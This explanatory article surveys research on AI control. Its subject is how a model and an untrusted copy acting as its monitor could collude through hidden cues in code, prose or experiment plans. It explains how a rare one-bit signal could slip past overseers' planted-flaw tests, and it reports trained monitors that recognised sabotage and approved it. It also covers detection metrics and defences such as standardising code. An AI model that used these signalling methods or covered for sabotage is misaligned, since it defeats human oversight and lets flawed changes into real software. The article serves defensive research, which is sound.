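# Collusion and hidden signals between AI models and untrusted AI monitors across kinds of task

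## What collusion between an AI model and its monitor means

An AI model and its monitor collude when the model doing a task and the model checking its work act together against the aims of the people who deployed them. The topic belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety research that seeks to get useful work out of models that may be misaligned, meaning they may pursue aims their developers did not intend. A common safeguard in that field is to have one model review another's output, which fails if the two collude.

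### Sender, monitor and overseers

Suppose a company has a coding model write a change to its payment software. Before anyone merges the change, a second copy of the same model reads it and decides whether a human engineer should review it. The model that wrote the code is the sender, and the copy that reads it is the monitor. The overseers are the people who deployed both, and they usually see only what the monitor passes to them. If the sender has slipped a weakness into the code and the monitor approves the change, the weakness goes into the payment software.

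Coding agents already review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base), according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Self-review has mixed results for ordinary bugs. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 116 programming problems, then had each review and correct its own drafts. The share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and stayed at 91.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model was hiding anything, so these figures are weak evidence of how well self-review would catch sabotage.

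Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Organisms of Collusion* that a capable model that nobody fully trusts may be used as a monitor because the model being monitored could outsmart a weaker one. This creates a risk of collusion, which they define, following the AI control researcher Buck Shlegeris, as the monitor recognising misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. Under this definition, a monitor that approves misbehaviour it failed to notice has made a mistake rather than colluded.

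The two copies need a signal, even though the monitor can see the bad code for itself, because overseers test their monitors. Suppose the overseers plant 50 flawed changes of their own among the real ones. A monitor that approves all bad code fails this test, but one that flags every flawed change except those carrying some cue from the sender gets a perfect score and gives no protection against the sender. As Khullar and colleagues summarise it, the worry in the earlier literature is likewise that a model keeps quiet when it infers that an action came from a copy of itself and was not part of an evaluation.

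### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it exists. Encryption, by contrast, hides what a message says but not that there is one. The standard thought experiment is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them both if anything looks suspicious. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that seem ordinary.

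*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) sets out the modern formal version, which has three procedures. The first generates a key that the two prisoners share. The second produces an innocent-looking text from the key and the secret message, and the third uses the key to recover the message from that text. The warden reads the same text as the second prisoner but doesn't have the key.

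A warden can also alter the messages it reads. American postal censors in the Second World War reworded telegrams in case the exact phrasing carried a hidden meaning. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?"

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, brought the problem to language models and introduced the term "secret collusion". They mean by it that AI agents coordinate against the rules their designer intended, and do so through hidden channels that look like normal communication. Their account of why this might happen needs no wish to deceive. Write an agent's objective as J = g + h, where g measures how well it does its main job and h how well it keeps to the conditions attached to the job. Suppose that colluding helps with the job, so that g is higher under collusion of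 either kind than under honest work. Suppose also that overseers penalise only the collusion they catch, so that h drops under open collusion and stays intact under secret collusion. Secret collusion then gets the higher g together with the full h, and J is larger than under either alternative. Training that rewards J would push towards it. (Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion, but that follows only if the penalty exceeds the gain.)

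In Simmons's prisoners' problem, the prisoner who receives the letter and the warden who inspects it want opposite things. With an untrusted monitor, one model does both jobs. The copy that inspects the code for the overseers is also the intended reader of the cue, as if the warden had hired the second prisoner to read the first one's mail. The overseers can still read a sample of the code themselves, or have it rewritten before the monitor sees it, but only the monitor reads everything, and it may have an interest in not reporting what it finds.

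The message can also be as short as one bit, because the sender has to convey only "let this pass", whereas an escape plan must include a time and a place. A defence that destroyed 99 of every 100 hidden bits would ruin the escape plan but might leave this message intact. However, a useful cue has to be rare in honest work. If half of all honest code contained it, half of the overseers' 50 planted flaws would contain it by accident, and the monitor would reveal the collusion by approving them. How rare the cue can be depends on how much free choice the work leaves its author, which researchers measure in bits and call entropy.

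### Four causes of the same wrong approval

If the overseers find out at all, they see a flawed change that the monitor approved. A deliberate signal between the model and the monitor is only one possible cause.

Two parties can also coordinate tacitly, with no signal between them. The best-known cases involve pricing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no channel to communicate. Language models can do the same. In the simulated markets of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient pricing agents ended up with prices 22% higher. The effect shrank to 3% with five agents, and coordination collapsed when one side was a different type of learning algorithm that could not interpret the other's price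 moves. Two copies of one model have almost no such difference between them.

For a monitor, tacit coordination would mean approving sabotage because it shares the sender's aims. Rivera and colleagues trained models to behave this way to study the result, and no cue passed between the copies. In one transcript, the monitor identified the sabotage in its reasoning, decided to cover for it, and approved it. Whether this is collusion is partly a matter of definition. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) holds that agents who do not communicate are coordinating, not colluding. But it counts observing another agent's past actions as communication, which would include a monitor reading the sender's code. The harm to the overseers is the same with or without a signal, which is a good reason to call both cases collusion.

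Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the action appears as its own. They think this bias is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion, although the consequences are similar.

Finally, both copies may unintentionally miss the same flaw. A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches flaws that the first misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this point to AI code review. Two reviewers that each miss one flaw in five will both miss only one in 25 if their errors are independent, but one in five if they miss the same flaws.

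Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better models may not reduce it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing directly by planting 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by one model found 42.7% of the errors, and a pair of reviews by different models found 56.7%. Diversity does not explain the whole gap, since two reviews by the stronger outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

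Honest misses can be common enough to distort the results of an experiment on collusion. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models shown 89 pieces of their own code, each with a security flaw confirmed by formal proof, overlooked the flaw in 19 of them. In a study by Rivera and colleagues, ordinary models that nobody had trained to collude approved 71–79% of their sabotaged research recommendations because the items were hard. Counting all these approvals as collusion would have greatly overstated it, so the researchers counted only those where the monitor's own reasoning identified the sabotage. The rate for the ordinary models then fell to 12–14%.

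The causes differ in what the monitor recognises and in what ought to change its verdict:

| Cause of the wrong approval | Does the monitor recognise the flaw? | Change that should alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate signal | Yes | Removing the cue |
| Tacit coordination | Yes | Using a monitor with different aims |
| Leniency towards its own work | Partly; it underrates the flaw | Presenting the work as somebody else's |
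| Shared honest miss | No | Using a monitor with different blind spots |

In practice, the changes in the right-hand column overlap. Rewriting code to remove a cue may also remove the style that lets a copy of the model recognise its own work, and a monitor from another developer probably has both different aims and different blind spots. A fall in approvals of bad code after such a change therefore does not by itself identify the cause.

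### Task families, transfer and two measures of detection

A task family is a group of tasks of one kind, such as writing code, summarising documents or running experiments. Transfer is how well a defence or a detector built on one family works on another. For example, Rose and colleagues train a detector on committee discussions, then test it on sabotaged code review and a card game.

Training a monitor to stop colluding on one kind of misbehaviour can also reduce collusion on other kinds, but success on the first kind does not show by how much. Rivera and colleagues retrained their colluding monitors on honest reviews of one kind of misbehaviour, gaming a grading rubric, and then measured collusion on four other kinds. With three of the four training methods, collusion on those four fell from 91% to between 14% and 20%. The fourth method removed 58% of the collusion on those kinds, while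 two of the others removed 81% and 83%, although all three led the monitor to flag 98–99% of rubric-gaming cases. The same model had learned all five behaviours through similar training, which may have made transfer easier than it would be for collusion that arose on its own.

Many detectors give each piece of work, or each agent, a suspicion score. Some of them are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The most common summary of such a detector's performance is its AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Recall at 1% false alarms is a more practical measure. It is the share of bad cases the detector catches when its alarm threshold is set to wrongly flag one good case in a hundred. At that threshold, a company that puts 10,000 good submissions a day through the detector will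 have people reading 100 of them unnecessarily, and may not tolerate more.

A detector can do very well on AUROC and badly on recall. Take 1,000 good submissions and 100 bad ones, and rank them by suspicion:

- at the top, 15 bad submissions
- next, 20 good ones that happen to look odd
- then the other 85 bad ones
- at the bottom, the remaining 980 good ones

Pairing each of the 100 bad submissions with each of the 1,000 good ones gives 100,000 pairs. The top 15 bad submissions outrank all 1,000 good ones, which makes 15,000 correctly ordered pairs, and the other 85 outrank 980 each, which makes another 83,300. The AUROC is therefore 98,300 / 100,000, or about 0.98. But a 1% limit allows only ten false alarms, and the detector reaches it after flagging ten of the 20 odd-looking good submissions. At that threshold, it catches only 15 of the 100 bad submissions.

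Ranking real detectors by AUROC can favor one that catches less collusion at a low false-alarm rate. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated boards of AI agents, some of which included colluders, voting on whether to merge a faulty code change. A crude rule that raised the alarm whenever any agent voted to approve had an AUROC of 0.98 but a recall of 15% at 1% false alarms, because honest boards sometimes approve bad code too. On a different task, committee decisions, one of their probes had a lower AUROC, 0.91, but caught 45% at the same false-alarm rate.

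Measuring recall at a strict false-alarm limit takes more data. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 honest discussions, so they could set the threshold using 19 false alarms, a rate of 1%. With 30 discussions, a single false alarm is a rate of more than 3%. The choice of honest cases also matters, because a detector tested only against ordinary honest work may be reacting to something other than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman included agents who coordinated in a private channel for honest reasons and agents who were told to collude and refused.

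### Three views of prevention

Researchers disagree about whether overseers can prevent a model from signalling to its monitor. One view is that every kind of work leaves the model some free choices, and that it can use these to encode a message as short as "let this pass". On this view, a defence that works on code closes off only the choices available in code, and the model could still signal through those available in a summary or an experiment plan.

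The opposing view is that overseers can remove the choices by standardising the work, which means rewriting it into a fixed form before the monitor reads it. If this works for one family of tasks, it should work for any other family for which someone can define such a form.

The remaining view starts from the prisoners' key. Two models can't use the room for a message if they have never agreed on what the message looks like. They would have to settle on a code without talking, perhaps through a focal point, an option each picks because it stands out. If that is the real obstacle, a result carries over to a new family of tasks when the models are equally unable to find a common code there, however much free choice the work allows.

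The three views thus give different answers to one question: does success against collusion in one task family say anything about another?

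## The case that every kind of work leaves room for a signal

Anyone who writes a function has to name its variables, and the function runs equally well whatever the names are. A summary can state the same fact in several ways, and an experiment plan can often list its runs in any order. The view that overseers cannot prevent signalling starts from choices like these, and it is stronger when they leave more freedom and when the message can be shorter.

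### Free choice in bits

The entropy of a choice depends on how many options an author has and how evenly authors use them. If an honest author takes option i with probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a variable has four equally natural names, each has probability 1/4, and the entropy of the choice is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If there are two ways to write a loop and programmers choose one of them 90% of the time, the common option contributes 0.9 × 0.152 bits and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322, for a total of about 0.47 bits. That is less than half the entropy of a fair coin toss, which also has two outcomes but carries 1 bit, because the loop choice is easier to predict.

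The entropies of the choices in a piece of work add up, as long as each one measures only the freedom that earlier choices left. Suppose a function has five variables, each with four equally natural names. If the author picks every name independently, the names have 10 bits of entropy in total, which means 1,024 equally likely versions of the function. If the first name commits the author to a style, each later name adds less than 2 bits.

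The total limits the message because the monitor has to work out the message from the finished code. Each message needs its own version, so a function with 1,024 equally likely versions can carry one of at most 1,024 messages, or 10 bits. When some versions are likelier than others, the entropy is the limit on average, provided the sender uses each version as often as an honest author would. A sender can exceed the limit by ignoring that condition, for example by writing the loop each way half the time, which sends a full bit with every loop. But over 20 loops it would use the rarer way about ten times, while honest programmers would use it twice, and a warden who counted would notice.

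"Let this pass" is a much shorter message than these limits allow. It needs a cue rare enough that the overseers' 50 planted flaws are unlikely to contain it by accident, and a few choices can provide one. Three independent 90/10 choices have only 1.4 bits of entropy in total, but the rarest of their eight combinations appears in one honest piece of work in 1,000. The chance that any of the 50 planted flaws would contain it is about one in 20. Counting how often the combination appears would not help the overseers much either. A sender that sabotaged one change in 1,000 would raise its frequency from one to two in 1,000. Overseers would need roughly 10,000 changes to detect that increase confidently, even if they already knew which combination to count.

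### Two definitions of an undetectable message

Cryptographers have turned the idea of a warden who counts into formal definitions. The cryptographer Christian Cachin compared two probability distributions: P for honest work, and Q for work that carries a message. The difference between them is the relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For the sender that packs a full bit into every loop, it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits per loop. That is exactly the amount by which the sender oversteps the loop's 0.47 bits. When the relative entropy is small, no warden can do much better than guess, however much computing power it has. Perfect security in Cachin's sense, as *Communications approach to image steganography* (2002) states it, means that the two sets of statistics are identical.

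A computational version came from Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, which first appeared in 2002. Their warden has limited computing time and plays a game. It sends requests to a source that either always returns honest work or always returns work with a hidden message, and it has to decide which. Its advantage is

Adv = |Pr(it answers "hidden" when there are messages) − Pr(it answers "hidden" when there are none)|

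and a system is secure if every warden with realistic resources has an advantage close to zero. The warden starts with a great deal of information. It knows the method, the past correspondence and the distribution of honest work, and it even chooses which messages the sender has to hide. It lacks only the key.

Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography in this sense is possible if, and only if, two conditions hold. One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, must exist (most of modern cryptography already assumes that they do), and the sender must be able to draw samples of honest work. The work must also keep offering real alternatives, which they measure by minimum entropy. Minimum entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely option, so the 90/10 loop has a minimum entropy of 0.15 bits rather than 0.47. For a broad class of methods, a warden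 who draws enough samples can detect a sender that hides more bits than the minimum entropy of its work.

The two definitions differ in what they assume about honest work. Cachin's treats each item as an independent draw from one distribution, which describes code poorly because a programmer who has used one naming style in a file will probably use it again. Hopper and colleagues let each item depend on everything before it. Their key can also be short, whereas they say Cachin's definition needs shared secrets of unlimited length.

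Both definitions need a known distribution of honest work for comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseers of language models don't have one. To collect samples of a model's honest reasoning, overseers would have to know which of its reasoning hides nothing, which is what they are trying to find out. Samples from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies so much between models. Code review has the same problem. If a sender has left cues in its work since the day a company deployed it, the company's archive of supposedly normal changes contains those cues.

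This gap in knowledge hurts the overseers but has little effect on the sender. Hopper and colleagues assume a well-informed warden to prove that the message stays hidden even from one, and an ignorant warden is easier to fool. The sender only has to be able to produce honest work, which a language model does whenever it does its job properly.

### Where the choices lie in different kinds of work

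| Task family | Where the author is free | What narrows the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Names, layout, equivalent algorithms | The program has to run; a house style may dictate names and layout |
| Prose | Wording, order of points | The facts and the length limit |
| Images | Positions, colours | Legibility and the data behind a chart |
| Experiments | Order of runs, settings | Cost and customary practice |

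Even when a task has only one right answer, such as adding a column of figures, a sender could still signal by varying how long it takes. The model of Hopper and colleagues also covers timing, such as an extra half-second pause between words, and actions, such as a disk access. A monitor that saw only the answer would not receive a signal sent through timing.

Code is the kind of task with the best evidence, but it leaves less freedom per token (the word fragments that models read and write) than ordinary text. Programming languages offer few ways to express the same thing, and one wrong token can break a program. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Who Wrote this Code* when they tried to watermark programs. A watermark is a statistical mark that lets people recognise a model's output later, and it needs free choices just as a cue does. A standard watermark strong enough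 for reliable detection cut the share of correct programs from 33.4% to 25.3% on one set of Python problems, and from 26.3% to 8.6% on a set of data-science problems.

When Lee and colleagues confined the mark to the places where the model had a real choice, the shares of correct programs recovered to 32.6% and 18.8%, and detection was still reliable. So the code did have room for a signal, mostly in a few places. Variable names provided much of that room but not all of it, since the detector still had an AUROC of about 0.8 after the researchers renamed every variable. Forcing more variety on the model by having it sample tokens more freely, with no watermark, reduced the share of correct programs on the first set of problems from 33.4% to 18.3%.

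These models date from 2023, but later ones also write code with low entropy. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) measured the entropy of every token that two open models produced while writing seven routines for graphics processors in six programming languages. The average per token ranged from just under 0.06, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b writing in the common language CUDA or the similar HIP, to 0.160, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next writing in the more obscure TVM IR. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, the range is 0.08 to 0.23 bits per token.

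That is very little per token, but the total grows with length. Lee and colleagues used Python problems whose human solutions averaged 57 tokens. At the rates for graphics code, a function of that length would have 5 to 13 bits, and a 2,000-token change would have about 160 to 460.

Only part of this room is usable. Both models had higher entropy in TVM IR than in CUDA on all seven routines, probably because they had seen less TVM IR in training. A model split between a right token and a wrong one can have the same entropy as a model split between two equally good ones, but only the latter can use the choice for a signal without risking a bug. The totals therefore overstate the room for a signal in code, and the averages alone don't show by how much.

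*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) estimates the uncertainty in human-written text by measuring how well language models predict each next character in long passages. The paper infers that in some kinds of long text the remaining uncertainty is below half a bit per character, which is at most a little over 2 bits per token. In web pages, the models' uncertainty kept falling for about 10,000 characters, so the last page of a long document adds fewer bits than the first. Poems were much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles.

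Two bits per token is about ten times the highest figure for graphics code, but the two figures measure different things. The code figures describe what a model writes once it has its instructions. The prose figure also includes uncertainty about what the text will say, and someone summarising a given report can't change its facts. Models also write more predictably than people, with lower entropy per word than a large sample of natural American speech, according to *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026). Prose very probably leaves more freedom per token than code, as Lee and colleagues found in practice, but these numbers don't show that it leaves ten times as much.

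Images can vary in many places. If each pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 photograph left only a hundredth of a bit of freedom, the total would still be 10,000 bits. A chart that a model draws with plotting code leaves less room because the code fixes every pixel, so the model can vary only what the code lets it set, such as label positions, the colour scheme and the range of an axis.

An experiment plan can, in theory, leave considerable room for a signal. Five independent runs can go in 120 different orders, which is 6.9 bits if all orders are equally natural. But models may use only a fraction of this freedom. In *Prior Knowledge or Search*, gpt-oss-120b looked for the minimum of test functions with five adjustable settings. After 50 trials, it had explored 12% of the possible settings by a rough measure of coverage, against 41% for a standard search algorithm. When tuning code for graphics processors,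 models kept going back to the same customary values. A habit this strong leaves little room for a message that has to look normal. Any departure from it also stands out equally to a monitor looking for a cue and to overseers who know the habit.

### From Lampson's bill to a single bit

Computer security met a version of this problem half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages isn't enough, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. If the customer insists on a restricted form of bill, Lampson estimated, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". To get it to zero, the customer has to work out the bill, as in an industrial purchase order,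 and the owner can only accept or refuse. (Rewriting a sender's code before the monitor reads it follows the same principle.)

Lampson described other leaks. For example, a program can signal to another by varying how heavily it loads the machine. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A less demanding option, for customers who could tolerate some leakage, was to limit how many bits the hidden channels could carry.

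That trade-off is sensible if every leaked bit does about the same damage. Ten random bits from a database of a million customers are useless. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that the trade-off fails when the program and its owner can both reason about what to leak.

The argument begins by moving the billing routine into a large proprietary program that the customer can neither run nor rewrite. This removes the customer's best remedy and leaves only a check that a bill looks plausible. The total leak is still limited to the capacity of one bill times the number of bills.

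Next, Schroeder de Witt treats the program and its owner as strategic agents that share some knowledge of the world. Both can see that one fact about a customer, such as whether the customer will probably default on a loan, would do more damage if leaked than the rest of the record. Because that fact stands out to both, neither has to tell the other which one it is. The bill then has to convey only yes or no, so a single bit may be enough. The limit on how much can leak still holds, but even a small leak can now do a lot of harm.

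Schroeder de Witt then argues that trained AI models fit this description. Nobody can completely specify what such a model does, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channel. Agents that learn to cooperate can usually settle on any of several equally effective conventions, and an outsider who cannot repeat the training cannot predict which one they learned.

A limit on capacity still supports a conclusion about harm, in this account, if at least one of three things is true:

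- The sender is not strategic, so it has no reason to prefer the damaging fact to any other.
- The two parties have too little in common for a damaging fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

The capacity condition is very hard to meet when the monitor is untrusted. The monitor doesn't know whether a flaw is the sender's or part of the overseers' test. With 50 planted flaws for every real one, that fact has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, less than a third of the entropy of the single 90/10 loop. Even this threshold is generous, since a channel that carried 0.13 bits about the fact would reveal nearly all of it. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter condition, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact. Overseers who relied on capacity alone would have to remove practically every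 free choice from the work.

Limiting a channel's capacity still helps against other kinds of collusion. If the sender wanted to pass the monitor a long plan or the contents of a database, the harm would depend on sending many bits, so cutting the channel from 400 bits to 4 would prevent most of it.

The one-bit argument also weakens the case that a defence tested on code is likely to fail on prose because prose has more entropy. If a fraction of a bit is enough, both have far more entropy than the sender needs, and a function of 57 tokens is already unsafe. Entropy per token would then predict how much work it takes to close the channel in each task family, but not which families are safe.

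Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as models improve. More capable overseers are better at monitoring and at reducing capacity, but neither limits harm in this setting, and more capable agents are better at exploiting whatever capacity is left. This prediction is based on the note's argument, and the note contains no experiment that tests it.

### Room for a signal and the ability to use it

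The arguments so far concern whether a channel exists, not whether a model can use it. Hopper and colleagues prove their results for parties that share a secret key, can run cryptographic functions and can draw as many samples of honest work as they like. A model that writes code one token at a time has none of these resources unless somebody provides them, and according to Anwar and colleagues, current models show only early signs of steganographic ability.

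Randomness is one obstacle, because a sender has to reproduce the natural mix of choices to stay hidden. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only with a perfect source of samples, which a human being might not be. Language models may not be one either. *Prior Knowledge or Search* cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2026) in which models tried to generate random numbers but failed standard tests of independence, although they could convert random seeds from outside into the right distribution. A model's everyday output varies because the software around it draws each token at random. A sender that deliberately tried to imitate a 90/10 mix could easily get the proportions wrong.

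A one-bit cue needs none of that machinery, so weak steganographic skills don't rule it out. But it also isn't guaranteed to stay hidden. The theorems show that parties with a key can hide a message from a warden who knows everything else, and the one-bit argument shows that a tiny message can do great harm. Neither shows that two models without a key can send a tiny message that overseers can't notice, and the pessimistic view depends on something close to that.

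The weakest part of this case is the convention the two models would need to share. Schroeder de Witt explains how shared knowledge settles which fact is worth leaking. That is easy for a sender and its monitor, since both would know the question is whether to let a change pass. But they also have to agree on which feature of the code means yes. If 1,000 features could serve equally well, the monitor needs about 10 bits of information before the first cue arrives to know which one to look for. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary evidence that independent agents' ability to arrive at compatible schemes depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Two copies of one model have a great deal of common knowledge, but they may have no repeated interaction if each review starts afresh.

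The overseers also have an advantage that neither Lampson's customer nor Simmons's warden had. If two copies of a model share a convention through their weights, the company running them has those weights too. It can run a third copy, show it many variants of one flawed change, and see which variants alter the verdict. This could fail if the model recognises the exercise as a test. Even so, a convention in the weights is a weaker secret than a key the warden has never held.

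## The case that standardising the work removes the signal

Standardising the work can remove a hidden signal before it reaches the monitor, even if the overseers don't know what the signal is. Suppose a simple program rewrites every code change into one fixed form before the monitor reads it, deleting the comments and renaming the variables in order of appearance. If the sender used a comment or a variable name to mean "let this pass", the monitor never sees it and so can't respond to it.

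A detector, by contrast, has to recognise the cue, so a better-hidden cue can escape it. Standardising removes any cue that lies in something the rewrite discards, including cues that nobody has thought of. This holds however capable the two models are and however they came to agree on a code.

### What a fixed form removes and what it leaves

Let C be the code that the sender writes and K its standard form. Each C has exactly one K, so the entropy of the code splits into two parts:

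H(C) = H(K) + H(C|K)

Standardising removes all of the sender's freedom to choose among versions that share a standard form, which H(C|K) measures, but none of the freedom to write code with a different standard form, which H(K) measures.

In the earlier example of a function with five freely named variables, renaming them in order of appearance removes all 10 bits of entropy in the names. Now suppose the author can add up a list with either a loop or the language's built-in sum, and that both are equally common. This choice adds an eleventh bit. If the rewriting program has a rule that turns such loops into sums, it removes that bit too. Otherwise, the bit reaches the monitor.

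That bit would make a bad cue on its own because it is far too common in honest code. Even three leftover choices of this kind have only eight combinations, so any given combination would appear in about six of the overseers' 50 planted flaws. Standardising can therefore work without removing every free choice.

Standardising fails if the choices it leaves open allow a combination that is rare in honest work. Ten choices between two equally common options would be enough, as would three of the 90/10 choices described earlier. Overseers could reduce this risk by sending any code that the program cannot standardise to a human reviewer.

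### Layout, names and structure

Layout and comments are the easiest things to standardise. A formatting tool converts a program into a tree of its operations, then prints the tree with fixed spacing and line breaks. Comments have no effect when the program runs, so the tool can leave them out.

Standardising names takes more care, because a tool can safely rename a variable that only one function uses but has to keep any name that other code relies on, such as the name of a library function or a database column. It also has to keep the messages the program shows its users, so some free choice of wording remains.

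Structure is the hardest to standardise. Two independent steps can go in either order, and a programmer can write one calculation in many ways. A tool can have a rule for each known equivalence, but it can't cover every equivalence, because a theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. H(K) therefore never reaches zero for code in general, although it may get small for short routine functions.

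Code suits this treatment because overseers can test a program before and after the rewrite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disappearing Ink* with four off-the-shelf obfuscators, tools designed to make a program hard to read without changing what it does. Three never broke a program that had passed its tests. The fourth, PyMinifier, broke 0.21% of such programs. In the cases the researchers inspected, it had replaced a one-item list with the item itself.

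Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, so passing them doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. A company can limit this risk by running the rewritten version that the monitor read, so that any changes the rewrite made have at least been reviewed. A formatter or renaming tool also follows fixed rules that people can inspect, so the overseers don't have to trust another AI model to do the rewriting.

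Standardising code removes the comments and meaningful names that help a reviewer understand what it is supposed to do. A monitor reading a function whose variables are called v1 to v9 may miss ordinary bugs it would otherwise have caught. Zhang and colleagues judged the rewritten code only by its tests, so their results don't show how much harder it is to review.

### Watermarks as known signals

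Researchers rarely get to study a real cue, but watermarks are a useful substitute. Researchers insert the watermark themselves and have the key needed to detect it, so they can measure how much of it survives a rewrite.

In the most common design, the preceding tokens and a secret key divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key counts them. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, its score is

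z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its expected value. With half the vocabulary green, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones by chance. If it contains 120, z is 20 / 7.07, or 2.8. A text of 50 tokens with the same 60% share of green has a z of only 1.4. A rewrite can therefore weaken a watermark in two ways, by replacing marked tokens and by shortening the text.

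Renaming variables does limited damage. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) renamed growing shares of the variables in watermarked Python programs. Two of the four watermarks they tested kept an AUROC of around 90%. A third, the method of Lee and colleagues, fell below 80%, which fits what Lee's group had found after renaming every variable. Gu and colleagues report that the fourth fell below 20%, which is odd because a detector that has lost its signal should score about 50%.

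Deleting comments had a larger effect. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested several watermarks on the output of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b, a small coding model, as it solved 164 Python problems. Detectors for two existing watermarks recognised 87% of the complete outputs, but only 16% and 21% after the researchers removed everything except the code. Lin and colleagues also designed a watermark to withstand this removal by marking only tokens that follow words on a secret list, but its detection rate still fell from 85% to 35%.

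Much of the signal in these outputs was evidently outside the code. In Lin and colleagues' printed example, the deleted text is a paragraph after the program explaining how it works. Some of the fall is also due to the text being shorter, as the formula for z shows, so the figures don't mean that comments held four-fifths of the watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tested three watermarks on two models, in Python and JavaScript, and found that obfuscating the code removed nearly all of the watermark signal. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each watermark had settings that gave an AUROC above 0.9 while the model kept at least 80% of its usual success rate on the problems. After obfuscation, the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing, in all but nine of 1,280 results. In those nine, the watermark had already reduced the model's success rate by at least a fifth. The result also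 held for larger tasks from real software projects.

These results support standardising less strongly than they appear to, because they partly reflect how fragile watermarks are. In most of these tests, the green list at each step depended on the four tokens before it, so changing one token also disturbed the marks on the next four. PyMinifier, which did little more than compact the code, brought 97.5% of its results into the range near guessing. In one example that Zhang and colleagues print, it left every variable name unchanged, so a cue carried by a variable name would have survived.

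In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang and colleagues model obfuscation as a random walk. At each step, a tool makes one harmless, reversible change, such as renaming a variable or inserting a line that does nothing. They prove that after enough steps, the result depends only on the set of programs the tool can reach, not on which program in that set it started from. Random rewriting thus removes the same freedom as a fixed form, the part called H(C|K) above.

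To conclude that the watermark disappears altogether, they have to assume that the set itself contains no information about it. If so, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary code will flag only 1% of watermarked code after the rewrite. They checked this assumption by running 30 random walks of 100 steps from each of 1,620 strongly watermarked programs. For 96% of the programs, a statistical test at the 5% level found no significant difference between the detector's scores after the walks and its scores on ordinary code. If the assumption were true for every program, one would expect about 95%, although 30 walks per program could be too few to detect a faint trace of the watermark.

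The assumption is reasonable for a watermark, whose key acts on individual tokens regardless of how the program works. It is much less safe for a sender that knows about the rewrite, which could choose a feature that the rewrite preserves. Zhang and colleagues propose that future watermarks should depend on what the code does in order to survive obfuscation, but they only outline such a design. Their experiments therefore show that rewriting destroys signals in the wording of code when those signals were not designed to withstand it.

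### A model's style after the rewrite

Research on identifying which model wrote a program is less favourable to this case. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected C programs from eight models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. With five candidate models, their best classifier was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also distinguished two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 97.6% accuracy.

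Comments were the strongest clue they found, but far from the only one. A simpler classifier's accuracy on the five models was 92.7% with comments and still 85.5% without them. These figures may slightly overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates and the test programs probably included many near-copies of training tasks.

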